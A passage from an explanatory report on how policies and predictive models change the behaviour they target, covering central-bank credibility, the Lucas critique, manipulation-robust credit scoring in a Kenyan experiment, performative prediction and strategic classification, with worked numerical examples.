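The analogy with Newcomb's problem is weakest here, because today's inflation *causes* people's distrust in the next period, so an act-level calculation that looks one period ahead includes it. A causal decision theorist in charge of the central bank would keep inflation at 1% to avoid that distrust, but would take both boxes from a predictor they will never meet again. Reputation lowers the loss from 8 to 0.5. It can't remove the last 0.5 in this example, because the bank still takes the current period's expectations as given.

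The result depends heavily on how long people stay suspicious. If they expected 4% inflation for three periods after a broken promise, the loss from cheating on a zero-inflation rule would be 8 × (0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216) = 9.4. That exceeds the gain of 8, so the bank could credibly promise zero. Barro and Gordon had no satisfactory way to decide which length of punishment would prevail. They also note that this pattern of trust can't be rational if everyone knows when the game will end. The bank would have nothing to lose by inflating in the last period, so people would expect it to. It would then have no reputation to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

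### Changing the reasoning or the options

A bank could try to avoid the loss of 8 by changing how it reasons or what it is able to do.

McCallum (1997), in *Crucial issues concerning central bank independence*, defends the first approach. He sees no reason to presume that a central bank without a binding commitment will give in to the temptation every time, since it can understand the argument as well as any economist and keep average inflation low. The economist Scott Sumner, writing for Econlib in 2024, compares this to a player who hears the game explained and becomes sincere and honest before the predictor fills the boxes.

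Timing is essential in Sumner's version. A player converted after the prediction gets an empty box, and a central bank that changes its reasoning while people still expect 4% inflation raises its loss from 8 to 16. With d = 0.6, a loss of 8 in every period adds up to 8/(1 − 0.6) = 20. If people come to expect zero inflation after one period, the bank loses 16 once and nothing afterwards, so it does better by changing. If they need two periods, the total is 16 + 0.6 × 16 = 25.6, and the bank would have done better to keep inflating. After the Fed changed its policy in 1979, the Phillips curve showed little sign of new expectations until 1982.

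The second approach removes the tempting option. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress pass rules for monetary policy that take effect only after two years, when people have had time to adjust. They wanted the rules to be simple, so that everyone would notice a violation. The equivalent in Newcomb's problem is to arrange, before the prediction, to be unable to take the transparent box. Causal decision theory recommends this too, because the arrangement causes the predictor to fill the opaque box.

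Governments mostly chose a looser form of commitment. Dozens of other central banks were already independent by the time of the Bank of England Act 1998, according to *The fallacies of central bank independence* (Forder, 2022). The reasoning, as Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* (2018) explains, is that officials with long terms and a legal mandate won't sacrifice low inflation for a brief boom. In Barro and Gordon's formula, this amounts to raising d. An official whose d is 0.9 instead of 0.6 can credibly promise 0.2% inflation instead of 1%.

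A strict rule has a drawback if circumstances change. Suppose b is 2 in quiet times and 6 in emergencies, each equally likely, and people form their expectations before they know which it will be. A bank without a rule creates 2% or 6% inflation and loses 6 on average. Under a rule of constant zero inflation, the loss is 0. Under Barro and Gordon's ideal rule, the bank creates 2% inflation in emergencies and makes prices fall by 2% in quiet times. People then expect zero inflation on average, and the average loss is −2. The bank has to accept a slump that looks needless in quiet times so that it can surprise people when a surprise is most valuable.

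People can't enforce such a rule if only the bank knows whether there is an emergency, because it could always declare one. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe find that the best solution to this kind of problem is a legal cap on inflation, with the bank free to choose any rate below it. The stronger the bank's temptation to inflate, the lower the cap should be, and if the temptation is strong enough, the bank should have no freedom.

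McCallum doubts that delegation solves the problem. He argues that any trouble caused by the lack of a binding commitment applies to the government and the central bank together. A legislature that made the bank independent can change the law again, so the public has to predict the legislature as well.

The blog post *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* concludes from the economic case that philosophers don't need new decision theories. Under ordinary theory, someone who can commit beforehand should commit to taking one box, and someone already facing the boxes should take both. A commenter objected that the designer of an AI system can always commit beforehand, and still has to choose a decision procedure that will take one box when the time comes. For a program, then, a change in how it reasons can itself be the commitment. The post replies that this assumes nobody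 can edit the program later. An owner who could rewrite the code after the other side had read it would be tempted to do so, just as a central bank is tempted to break a promise that people have just believed.

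## Reforms that the public expects

Governments can reverse almost any reform, including central bank independence, and people know this. Lucas's remedy was to compare rules after working out how people would behave under each, but it treats every rule as permanent. Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon (1984), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: Note*, applied his critique to this remedy. People who have seen governments change their rules will expect further changes and act on that expectation. An economist who ignores this makes the same mistake with rules that Lucas found in older models' treatment of single tax changes.

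Expected reforms can change behavior before they happen. In the tax example, firms buy less equipment when they think a credit may come next year. They would do so even in a country that had never offered one.

### Students who choose engineering

Grossman (1984), in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, restates the objection with an example about students deciding when to study engineering. Government policy determines what it costs them. Fewer students enroll when this year's cost is high, but more enroll when they expect next year's cost to be high, because waiting is then less attractive:

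enrollment = a₀ + a₁ × (expected cost next year) − a₂ × (cost this year)

This year's cost has the larger effect, so a₂ is greater than a₁. For illustration, let a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 4, with enrollment in hundreds of students and costs in thousands of dollars. Each year's cost is a normal cost, which represents the policy regime, plus a random deviation.

If the normal cost had always been $1,000 higher, this year's cost would keep 400 students away. But next year's cost would be higher too, so 300 of them would see no point in waiting and would enroll after all. Enrollment would be lower by a₂ − a₁ = 1, or 100 students.

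Now suppose the normal cost rises by $1,000 this year and students expect half of the increase to remain next year. The higher current cost again keeps 400 students away, but the expected future cost brings back only 150, since many would rather wait for the cost to fall. If ρ is the share of the increase that remains a year later, enrollment falls by a₂ − ρa₁, which here is 2.5, or 250 students.

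| Share of the increase that remains a year later (ρ) | Fall in enrollment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 130 |
| 0.99 | 103 |
| 1 | 100 |

An economist who compares permanent regimes will forecast a fall of 100 in every row. Lucas partly guarded against this error in 1980, in a passage that Kocherlakota quotes, by limiting the method to rules that are well understood and "relatively permanent". But in this example the rule has to be nearly permanent for the forecast to be accurate. With ρ = 0.9, more than half of the increase remains after six years, yet the forecast is still too small by almost a quarter.

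The error is this large because students can easily shift their plans between years. If a₁ were 1 instead of 3, enrollment would fall by 310 with ρ = 0.9 and by 300 with a permanent increase, and the difference would hardly matter.

### Counterfactuals and forecasts

According to Grossman, the two calculations answer different questions. The fall of 100 is a *counterfactual*, which describes how things would be if the country had always had a different fixed rule. The fall of 250 is a *forecast* of what will happen if the rule changes now, in a country where rules do change. He thinks Lucas and Sargent presented the counterfactual as a forecast. One can't even ask for the forecast in a model where the normal cost never changes, because the model rules out the event being forecast.

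The two questions also require different data. If the normal cost has shifted many times, an economist can regress enrollment on both this year's cost and the normal cost. In the example, the coefficients would be −4 and +1.5. A shift raises both costs by the same amount, so the forecast is −2.5. The economist doesn't need to know how much of the 1.5 reflects students' willingness to wait (a₁) and how much reflects the persistence of the shift (ρ).

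The counterfactual does require a₁ itself. If the normal cost has never changed, the economist can't estimate a₁ from the data alone, because every student in the record expected the same cost next year. The economist has to rely on a theory of how students choose. So the counterfactual requires the structural estimates that Lucas recommended, but a forecast doesn't if the past contains enough changes of the same kind.

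Assuming a fixed regime can also distort the estimates. Suppose the normal cost and the random deviations vary by the same amount, and an economist who believes the normal cost is constant runs a regression on this year's cost alone. The estimate of a₂ will be 3.25 instead of 4, because a high cost this year is often a sign of a high cost next year. Grossman makes a related complaint about 1978 work in which Salih Neftci and Sargent looked for breaks between policy regimes but assumed that people in each regime expected it to last.

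Later models drop that assumption. In *Endogenous Monetary Policy Regime Change*, the central bank switches rules when a variable such as inflation crosses a threshold, and people know this. The possibility of a switch can by itself have sizable effects.

Expecting a reform can also make sensible people look irrational. Suppose inflation is 6% under the current regime and 2% under another, and people know there is a 10% chance each year of switching to the second. Until the switch, they forecast 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6% every year, and inflation turns out 0.4 points higher. *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts* (Hajdini and Kurmann, 2024) shows that such errors are not enough to reject rational expectations.

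### No choice left to advise on

A model that includes the probability of every reform also predicts what the government will do, at least on average, which makes it hard to see what an economist could still advise. Wallace and Sargent saw this problem in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Economic Policy* (1974), years before Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon raised their objection. In the 1976 published version, which Grossman quotes, Wallace and Sargent wrote that such complete rationality seems to exclude normative economics (the part that recommends policies) by "ruling out freedom for the policymaker".

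The problem extends to the economists who give the advice. Sent (2009) asks in *Accommodating Symmetry* why anyone should believe social scientists over the people they study if both are alike. If they are not alike, it is unclear what gives social scientists their privileged position. Sent concludes in *Sargent and the unbearable lightness of symmetry* (1998) that Sargent could not overcome this difficulty.

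O'Flaherty and Bhagwati (1997), in *Will Free Trade with Political Science Put Normative Economists out of Work?*, call the same problem the *determinacy paradox*. If a government's behavior is the outcome of voters, parties and officials all pursuing their own interests, telling it what to do makes as little sense as telling the San Andreas fault to be quiet. They distinguish this from the Lucas critique, which explains why some advice would turn out to be wrong if a government followed it, whereas the paradox concerns advice that no government would follow.

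One of their examples is a model by Guido Tabellini and Alberto Alesina in which the current majority of voters may lose power later. This majority borrows too much because a future majority with different priorities will have to repay the debt. Everyone would prefer a balanced-budget rule before knowing which side they will be on, but once they know, the majority wants the deficit. The model explains the deficit but includes nobody who is waiting for advice.

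An economist might try to avoid this problem by advising the people who write constitutions, which is similar to Lucas's step from single decisions to rules. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati reply that constitutional conventions are no less political than legislatures. New Jersey's constitution has a section on bingo games for senior citizens, which suggests that its writers were not impartial.

They also reject the idea that a government can choose freely whenever a model has several equilibria. In a simple model, a couple who want to spend the evening together may go to either the ballet or a football game. The couple will go to only one, for some reason that the model leaves out, so the existence of two equilibria in the model doesn't mean that an economist can choose between them.

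### Sargent's defense and Sims's alternative

By 1984, Sargent had accepted that his and Lucas's method contained an "internal contradiction". He still defended it because the complete models would "subvert normative economics". To recommend a regime, economists have to treat the choice as open. Grossman answers that the wish to give advice doesn't justify using an inconsistent model. In the engineering example, Sargent's approach does little harm if the new cost will last and few students saw it coming. But one can know this only by asking what students expected, and the method leaves that question out.

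In *Statistical Modeling of Monetary Policy and Its Effects* (2011), Christopher Sims criticizes economists for studying only permanent changes of rule, on the assumption that the rule had never changed before and that nobody expected it to change again. He would avoid the contradiction by treating policy changes as random events within the model, each with a probability. An apparent new regime is then usually a move within a larger one, whose pattern of changes people roughly know. Kocherlakota, who set out to formalize some of Sims's ideas, adds that officials rarely face a once-and-for-all choice between regimes.

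Officials may object that their decisions aren't random. Sims answers that a probability can describe what someone doesn't know. The public doesn't know what the central bank will decide next month, so it can assign probabilities to the options. The officials have no reason to regard their own choice as a lottery, and Sims sees "no paradox" in this difference. (He also says that Sargent's 1984 paper, which contrasted their views, did not describe his correctly.)

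Sims illustrates this with US data from 1929 to 1940. His small model predicts that government spending will be 10.7 plus 0.991 times last year's spending, so if spending was 200 last year, it predicts 208.9. An economist studying the effect of spending 230 could delete this equation and set spending to 230, as the do-operator requires, or keep the equation and assume a surprise of 21.1. Both calculations give the same effect, but the second shows how unusual the surprise would be. If surprises are typically about 5, the public has probably never seen one this large, and the model's simplifications become much less trustworthy. Leeper and Zha's test for modest interventions makes the same check.

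Keeping the policy equation also shows which policy one is evaluating. Haavelmo's 1943 model had none, so he kept income at a chosen level by altering the equation that set income equal to consumption plus investment. Sims objects that this equation is true by definition, so no policy can replace it. In effect, Haavelmo changed the government's rule from spending nothing to filling any gap between private demand and the chosen income. The government would then have to see every shock to consumption and investment in time to offset it exactly, which is much harder than setting a budget.

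Sims thinks the focus on permanent rules caused practical problems. According to *Monetary Policy Models*, many economists took Lucas to mean that they had nothing useful to say about a central bank's monthly decisions. Central banks still had to make those decisions, and their staffs kept using large models with little help from universities.

His alternative works best for changes that resemble earlier ones. In October 1979, the public had little experience to help it judge how likely the Fed's new policy was or how long it would last. An economist can still assign probabilities in such a case, but they will come largely from judgment, and the forecast will depend heavily on those probabilities.

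### Modeling the policymaker's aims

Grossman suggests treating policymakers as economists treat everyone else, as people with stable preferences who respond to changing circumstances. In the engineering example, the government has a target number of graduates, which might depend on its plans for new weapons. Each year it sets the cost of studying at the level it expects to produce that number. The number of graduates then equals the target, apart from chance events such as an unusual number of dropouts. An economist can therefore forecast the number of graduates by forecasting the target, without considering the cost of studying.

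How much the government has to cut the cost of studying depends on how long students expect the higher target for graduates to last. Suppose it wants 100 more graduates. If it wants them for one year only, a cut of $250 is enough, because students rush to use it. If half of the increase will remain next year, the cut has to be $400, because studying will still be fairly cheap then and some students will wait. If the increase is permanent, the cut has to be $1,000.

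So ρ, the persistence of a change in cost, comes from the persistence of the government's target. An economist can't ask what would happen if ρ alone were different, because a government with a more lasting target would also adjust the cost by a different amount. The Lucas critique therefore applies to the process that generates regimes as well as to the regimes themselves. Grossman responds by holding the government's preferences fixed and asking how its circumstances might change. This approach is only as sound as its assumption that governments have consistent goals. He had written in 1980 that the political process has only a limited ability to set such goals, but he defends the model on the grounds that governments may still behave *as if* they had them.

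Asking about aims can at least explain why governments ignore good advice. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati mention that economists had known since at least 1959 that higher tolls at peak hours on the Hudson River crossings could make people around New York much better off. Almost forty years later, economists still had little idea why no government had introduced these tolls, or what would persuade one to.

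Grossman also thinks that advice still has a role in a complete model. An adviser helps to solve the government's problem, while an economist who models the government only observes it. If the model predicts well, this is partly because advice helps cause what the government does, so predicting the outcome doesn't make the advice superfluous. But this doesn't settle what the adviser should recommend.

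### Deciding what others can predict

O'Flaherty and Bhagwati argue that "we should treat ourselves as exogenous", meaning that people should regard their own choices, including what advice they give, as open. In their example, a social scientist with a very good model of Columbia University's economics department could predict whether the two of them will drink their orange juice before their milk. They still have to decide, because they don't have access to the prediction. Even if they did, they would have to decide whether to believe it, which they compare to Newcomb's problem. They also cite the philosopher Isaac Levi, who argues that people can't predict their own decisions before making them, because predicting a decision would mean having already made it.

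Levi also thinks that if people can't use their own rationality to predict what they will do, they can't use rationality to predict others either. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati reject this step, which would make most of economics impossible, but they call their answer tentative.

Treating one's advice as open doesn't guarantee that anyone will take it. The adviser has to know something the listener doesn't, and their interests have to overlap. Governments' interests often don't overlap enough with the adviser's, so O'Flaherty and Bhagwati recommend advising citizens, who have more to learn from economists and may share more of their aims. They count Karl Marx and John Maynard Keynes as economists who did this. Public opinion can then change what governments do.

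The argument applies to anyone whose decisions others can predict, including an AI system. Someone with a copy of a program may be able to run it and learn its choice in advance. The program still has to work out the choice, and a correct prediction depends on how the program does so. If it stopped weighing the options because someone already knew its choice, it would be a different program and might choose something else.

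But an agent that treats its own choice as open can't assume that other people's expectations are open too. Suppose residents can't tell which rule the driverless cars are following, and the company has changed it so often that they think the cars are equally likely to slow for everyone or for no one. They then respond as they did to the cars that flipped a coin, so the company's choice of rule makes a difference of only 1 second, compared with 5 seconds when the rules are permanent.

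The residents are responding to how the company chooses policies, though the company thinks it is just choosing a policy. To change what they expect, the company would have to change how readily it revises its rules, and the residents would have to learn of the change.

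## Credit scores and applicants who learn the rule

Lenders that score applicants by machine learning usually keep the scoring rule secret and revise it often to stop applicants from learning what it rewards, but applicants learn anyway. In Kenya, lending apps judge people by how they use their phones, such as how often they call and text. In 2015, Bloomberg reported that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule, taken $30,000 in a day and vanished. Ordinary customers adjust their behavior too. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving money in mobile accounts was to qualify for bigger loans.

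Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) describe these cases in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They ran an experiment in Nairobi to test whether a lender could anticipate such changes. They measured how hard it was for people to change each phone behavior, then chose a rule that would still work after people responded to it.

### Paying people to use their phones differently

The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 indicators of phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app instead paid people according to a trait, such as income or intelligence, that it predicted from their phone use. The weekly payments were about as large as a typical loan from a Kenyan lending app, but participants didn't have to repay them.

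In the first 19 weeks, the app offered randomly chosen participants money for changing one behavior, such as 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text they sent in the evening. Others received a flat payment, and their phone use served as a baseline. Each extra cent offered per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while each extra cent offered per person called during working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people. The figure for texts is imprecise, but the responses taken together were clearly different from zero.

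To turn responses into costs, Björkegren and colleagues assumed that changing a behavior by d units costs a person ½cd². The first few extra texts are then easy, and each further one is harder. Someone who earns w cents per unit keeps going until the next unit costs as much as it pays, which happens at d = w/c. The estimates for a typical person were:

| Behavior | Cost c | Weekly change if each unit pays 1 cent |
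|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Number of people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |

People also differed in skill. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their behavior as someone at the 10th.

### How the costs change the rule

Differences in how easily applicants can change their behavior cause most of the score's loss of accuracy. Suppose a lender predicts income from one phone behavior. Both are measured as distances from the average, scaled to have a variance of 1, and they match exactly when nobody has a reason to manipulate. The rule adds w points to the score for each unit of the behavior, and applicants respond by raising the behavior by wg, where g is larger for people who find this easier.

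If g were the same for everyone, the lender could subtract the same amount from every score and lose nothing. But suppose g has a variance of 1.125 and no connection with income. The average squared error is then

(1 − w)² + 1.125w⁴

The first term is the error from giving a good predictor too little weight, and the second is the error from manipulation. An ordinary rule, fitted to data from before the rule existed, has w = 1. It would make no errors if applicants didn't respond, but because they do, its error is 1.125. Ignoring phones would be better, with an error of 1. The best weight is about 0.57, with an error of 0.30.

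Björkegren and colleagues did the same calculation with many behaviors. Their method chooses the weights that predict best after each person has changed each behavior by w/c, whereas an ordinary regression leaves that change out. To keep the rules simple enough to explain to participants, they allowed at most three behaviors in each. For income, the rules paid the following amounts, in cents per unit:

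| Behavior | Ordinary rule | Rule that anticipates manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | not used |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | not used | −0.121 |

A typical person would benefit from sending 11 fewer texts a week under the ordinary rule (0.395/0.035), but only 3 fewer under the other rule. The weight on calls hardly changes because calls are harder to manipulate.

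### What happened when participants saw the rules

In the last weeks of the experiment, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to participants whose phone use matched that of people with a certain trait, such as a high income. Participants were randomly assigned a payment rule, and whether they could see it was also random. Those who could see it got the formula and a calculator that showed how much they would earn for different behavior.

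The researchers knew each participant's actual traits, mostly from a survey, so they could compare each payment with the one the person should have received. The typical error across all the traits was:

| | Ordinary rule | Rule that anticipates manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants couldn't see the rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants could see the rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Forecast for participants who could see it | $7.78 | $4.02 |

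When participants could see the rule, the version that anticipated manipulation had an 11% smaller error (p = 0.021) across about 2,500 weekly results. For income alone, the errors were $3.68 and $3.48, but with only 164 weekly results, the difference could easily be due to chance. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), covered three traits and found errors of $4.93 and $4.31.

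If a lender published its ordinary rule, its error would grow by 23%, compared with only 9.3% if it switched to the other rule when it published. This matters for laws that require companies to explain automated decisions, because companies often object that publishing a rule would ruin it.

The forecasts in the last row, which were based on the estimated costs, ranked the two rules correctly. They were nearly right about the new rule but greatly overestimated how badly the ordinary one would do. The size of the improvement may not carry over to other uses. According to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), the researchers preferred traits for which the two methods produced clearly different rules, and these may be unusually sensitive to manipulation. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence, so most of the error had nothing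 to do with manipulation.

Participants who were told only to use their phones like a high earner tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. The estimates are too noisy to rule out chance, but they suggest that people respond to what they believe the rule is. A response function estimated under a published rule may therefore be wrong when the rule is secret.

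### What the method holds fixed

The method assumes that three things stay the same when the rule changes: each person's trait, how they would use their phone without incentives, and how hard it is for them to change that use. The last of these lets the researchers predict how people will respond to an untried rule, as preferences and technology do in Lucas's approach.

The experiment tested part of this. Behavior changed roughly in proportion to the payment, as the formula for costs implies, but people responded less to penalties than to rewards. The researchers couldn't measure precisely how paying for one behavior affects other behaviors, so they assumed it has no effect.

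Behavior can also become easier to change as people discover tricks. To allow for this, Björkegren and colleagues held focus groups on the easiest ways to change each behavior and discussed these with participants when they joined. But it is hard to anticipate every trick. In a related survey about payments for phone use, one respondent planned to call a friend and leave both phones on the table with the line open all day.

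In that survey, 171 people, most of them online workers in the United States, guessed how Kenyans would respond to payments. Their guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). Even so, in a simulation that predicted income with a published rule, using the guesses reduced the error from $3.88 to $3.64, while using the measured costs reduced it to $3.59. The guesses made no difference for intelligence. A lender that can't run an experiment might therefore still benefit from a rough idea of which behaviors are easy to fake.

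### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Most companies wait until a rule stops working and then refit it to recent data, without estimating costs. In the example with one behavior, a lender that starts with a weight of 1 and refits each time applicants respond gets weights of 0.47, 0.80 and 0.58, and eventually settles at 0.67. The error at that weight is 0.33, slightly more than the lowest possible error of 0.30.

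Retraining doesn't always settle on one rule. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a lender that uses three behaviors and found that it switched back and forth between two kinds of rule. Each new rule had a squared error below 2 on the data used to fit it and above 1,000 once people responded. A rule that anticipated the response had an error of about 7 in both cases. In a simulation with the costs from Kenya, retraining did nearly as well as their own method after about four rounds and then got worse.

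*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such feedback. Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model, such as the weights in a scoring rule. The data come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model in use, rather than from a fixed distribution as in ordinary machine learning. Perdomo and colleagues describe D(θ) as the result of a do-intervention that sets the model to θ. In this report's terms, that is a policy-level intervention, and D is the response function.

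A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data the first one produces. Retraining it on that data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the smallest error when each model is judged on the data it would produce. Stable and optimal models can differ even in a very simple case.

### The coin example as a loan

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. It can also describe a loan. Let X be 1 for applicants with a good record and −1 for those with a bad one. The lender predicts that an applicant will repay with probability ½ + θX, and it charges a lower interest rate when this number is higher. A lower rate makes repayment easier, so the true probability is

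½ + μX + εθX

where μ is the effect of the applicant's record and ε is the strength of the feedback from the prediction. Take μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25.

At first, the lender charges everyone the same rate, so θ = 0. It observes that 60% of applicants with good records repay and 40% of the others do, and sets θ to 0.1. Now the rates differ, and repayment moves to 62.5% and 37.5%, so the lender sets θ to 0.125. Each round of retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, which stops changing when

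θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.133

The best model is a different one. The average squared error of a model, judged on the data it produces, is

¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

which is smallest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2.

| | Stable model (θ = 0.133) | Optimal model (θ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted repayment, good record | 63.3% | 70% |
| Actual repayment, good record | 63.3% | 65% |
| Predicted repayment, bad record | 36.7% | 30% |
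| Actual repayment, bad record | 36.7% | 35% |
| Average squared error | 0.2322 | 0.2300 |

The stable model predicts both groups correctly. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between them, which makes the actual difference larger and individual outcomes easier to predict. It is optimal only for predictive accuracy. Under it, applicants with bad records pay more and default more often.

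Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call these two ways of reducing error *learning*, which means fitting existing data better, and *steering*, which means changing people so that they become easier to predict. If the lender tested θ = 0.2 on data collected under the stable model, the error would be 0.2367, so the new model would look worse than the old one. The test holds borrowers' behavior fixed, so it misses the effect of steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the extent to which a platform can steer people *performative power*, and suggest that the concept could help in antitrust investigations.

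### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

ε is the *sensitivity* of the data, or how far they move when the model changes by one unit. (The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance the points must move to turn one set into the other.) γ measures how sharply the loss, or penalty for errors, curves upward as the model moves away from its best value. β measures how much a change in a data point alters the slope of the loss, and so how strongly that change affects the model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the loan example this factor is 0.25, so each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance.

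A navigation app can show both outcomes. Suppose it predicts a delay of θ minutes on a road. A longer predicted delay sends more drivers elsewhere, so the actual delay is 20 − kθ minutes. The app then predicts the last delay it observed. With squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is k < 1. For k = 0.5, a first prediction of 10 minutes leads to delays of 15, 12.5 and 13.75 minutes, which approach 13.3. For k = 1.5, the same first prediction leads to delays of 5, 12.5 and 1.25 minutes, and the swings keep growing.

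A correct prediction exists even in the second case, since a forecast of 8 minutes would come true. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself by changing what people do. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that some public forecast will come true as long as the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Their argument does not guarantee that retraining will find that forecast.

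The condition is easier to meet if the model doesn't affect some of the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if at least a share α is unaffected, ε only has to be below γ/((1 − α)β). If half the drivers ignored the app when k = 1.5, the delay would be 20 − 0.75θ, and the predictions would settle at 11.4 minutes. But the result also requires that γ and β exist, which depends on the shape of the loss. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining isn't guaranteed to settle if any of these assumptions fails.

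A limit on ε is a much weaker assumption than the fixed costs in the Kenya experiment. The lender has to know only that people won't respond too strongly, not how they will respond. However, the theory also assumes that the function D never changes, so using the same model twice produces the same data. Applicants who keep discovering new tricks would violate this assumption, even if the lender kept the same rule.

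The weaker assumption also gives a weaker result, because retraining can settle on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the stable model can even be the worst one available. Suppose a lender invests an amount θ in a district and earns θz − ½θ², where z is how well local businesses are doing. Businesses do better with more credit, so z = 0.75θ. Each year the lender looks at z and chooses the amount that would be most profitable if z stayed the same, which is θ = z. Lending then falls by a quarter every year, toward zero. At zero, the lender has no reason to change its choice, because businesses without credit aren't worth lending to. But it earns nothing there, and it would have earned 0.25 at θ = 1.

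The same theory extends to reinforcement learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that Debmalya Mandal and colleagues studied learners whose policy changes how their surroundings react to each action, much as the cars' policy changed pedestrians' behavior at the crossing. Mandal and colleagues proved in 2023 that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the surroundings don't react too strongly. Like the ratifiable policies that reinforcement learners reach in Newcomb's problem, a stable policy isn't necessarily the best one.

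### Honest improvement and gaming

*Strategic classification* is the study of predictions about people who change their features to get a better decision. Early work treated every such change as gaming. But someone who saves money to get a bigger loan may also become more likely to repay it, and a lender would want to encourage that.

Past data can't show whether a rule that rewards saving will lead more applicants to repay. Suppose half of all applicants have savings, and 80% of them repay, compared with 60% of the rest. The same data would fit two explanations. If the gap exists because savings help people through a bad month, a rule that persuades everyone to save will raise repayment from 70% to 80%. If it exists because careful people both save and repay, and the savings themselves make no difference, repayment will stay at 70%.

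To choose the right rule, the lender has to know how changing an applicant's savings would affect repayment. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, proved that any procedure for designing rules that encourage real improvement must also solve a causal inference problem. If a procedure could reliably determine when to reward saving, the lender could use its answer to learn whether saving causes repayment.

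The Kenya experiment doesn't address this question, because its model excludes behaviors that affect the trait. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* gives the example of a student who "games" a test by studying and ends up knowing more. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) presents a learning method for such cases that accounts for changes in people's features and the resulting changes in outcomes.

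These methods usually sort features into those that cause the outcome and those that don't. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that this division can be meaningless, because people often change a feature by changing something the lender can't observe. An applicant can raise a savings balance by spending less, which may make repayment more likely, or by borrowing from a cousin for a day, which doesn't. The lender sees the same balance either way. An experiment that paid people to save would measure the average effect of whatever they did to earn the payment. A different reward could lead them to raise the balance in another way, with a different effect on repayment.

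### Who adjusts faster

The method from Kenya assumes that the lender chooses a rule first and applicants then respond to it. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) argues that the order depends on how fast each side adjusts. If applicants learn a rule within days and the lender revises it once a year, the lender leads and should choose the rule with their response in mind. If the lender retrains every night and applicants need months to change their habits, the applicants lead. The lender will adapt to whatever they do, and they can take this into account when deciding how much to manipulate.

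In one of the paper's examples, the lender and the applicants can both do better when the lender follows than when it leads. Only applicants who deserve a low score can manipulate their features, and only by a limited amount. Both sides benefit when deserving applicants are rare and the others can manipulate a lot. This is probably because a lender who retrains quickly soon discounts any manipulation, so applicants gain little from it. However, the example treats the manipulators as a single player and moves them all by the same amount. Real applicants act separately, and each may still gain by manipulating, since one person has almost no effect on the next version of the rule.

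Leading also requires the lender to keep its rule even when another fits the current data better. In the example with one behavior, the best weight was 0.57. Applicants manipulate less under that rule than under the ordinary rule, so their phones reveal more about their income. A lender that refits the rule to these data will raise the weight to 0.73 and expect its error to fall from 0.30 to 0.27, but the error will rise to 0.39 once applicants respond to the higher weight. The central bank faced the same temptation to change its policy when people expected low inflation.

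In *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik contrast a designer who can commit to a rule, such as a search engine or a government, with a credit market in which lenders compete. Each lender chooses the best rule for how applicants already behave, so the market ends up with the stable rule, a weight of 0.67 in this example. A lender that kept to 0.57 on its own would bear the cost of using a less accurate rule, while its rivals shared the benefit of less manipulated data. Frankel and Kartik mention government policy or collusion among lenders as ways to make the scores more accurate.

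## Pricing algorithms and rivals who respond

Two sellers offer similar products and have no costs. Each sells 10 − 2p + p′ units a day, where p is its own price in dollars and p′ is the other's. A seller that raises its price by a dollar loses two sales a day, one of them to the other seller. If each takes the other's price as fixed, as the competing lenders did with applicants' behavior, its most profitable price is (10 + p′)/4. Both then settle at $3.33 and earn $22.22 a day.

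One seller now considers charging $5. If the rival stays at $3.33, the seller will sell 3.33 units and earn $16.67. If the rival always matches the price, the seller will sell 5 units and earn $25. The act-level calculation therefore predicts a loss of $5.56 against a matching rival, when the seller would gain $2.78.

Charging $5 earns the seller more only if the rival raises its own price by more than two thirds of the seller's increase. If the rival raises its price by a share r of that increase, the seller earns 16.67 + 8.33r dollars. A rival that picks its own most profitable price would raise it by a quarter of the seller's increase, to $3.75, and the seller would earn $18.75. Against that rival, the best price to commit to is $3.57, which earns $22.32.

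### Price experiments that move together

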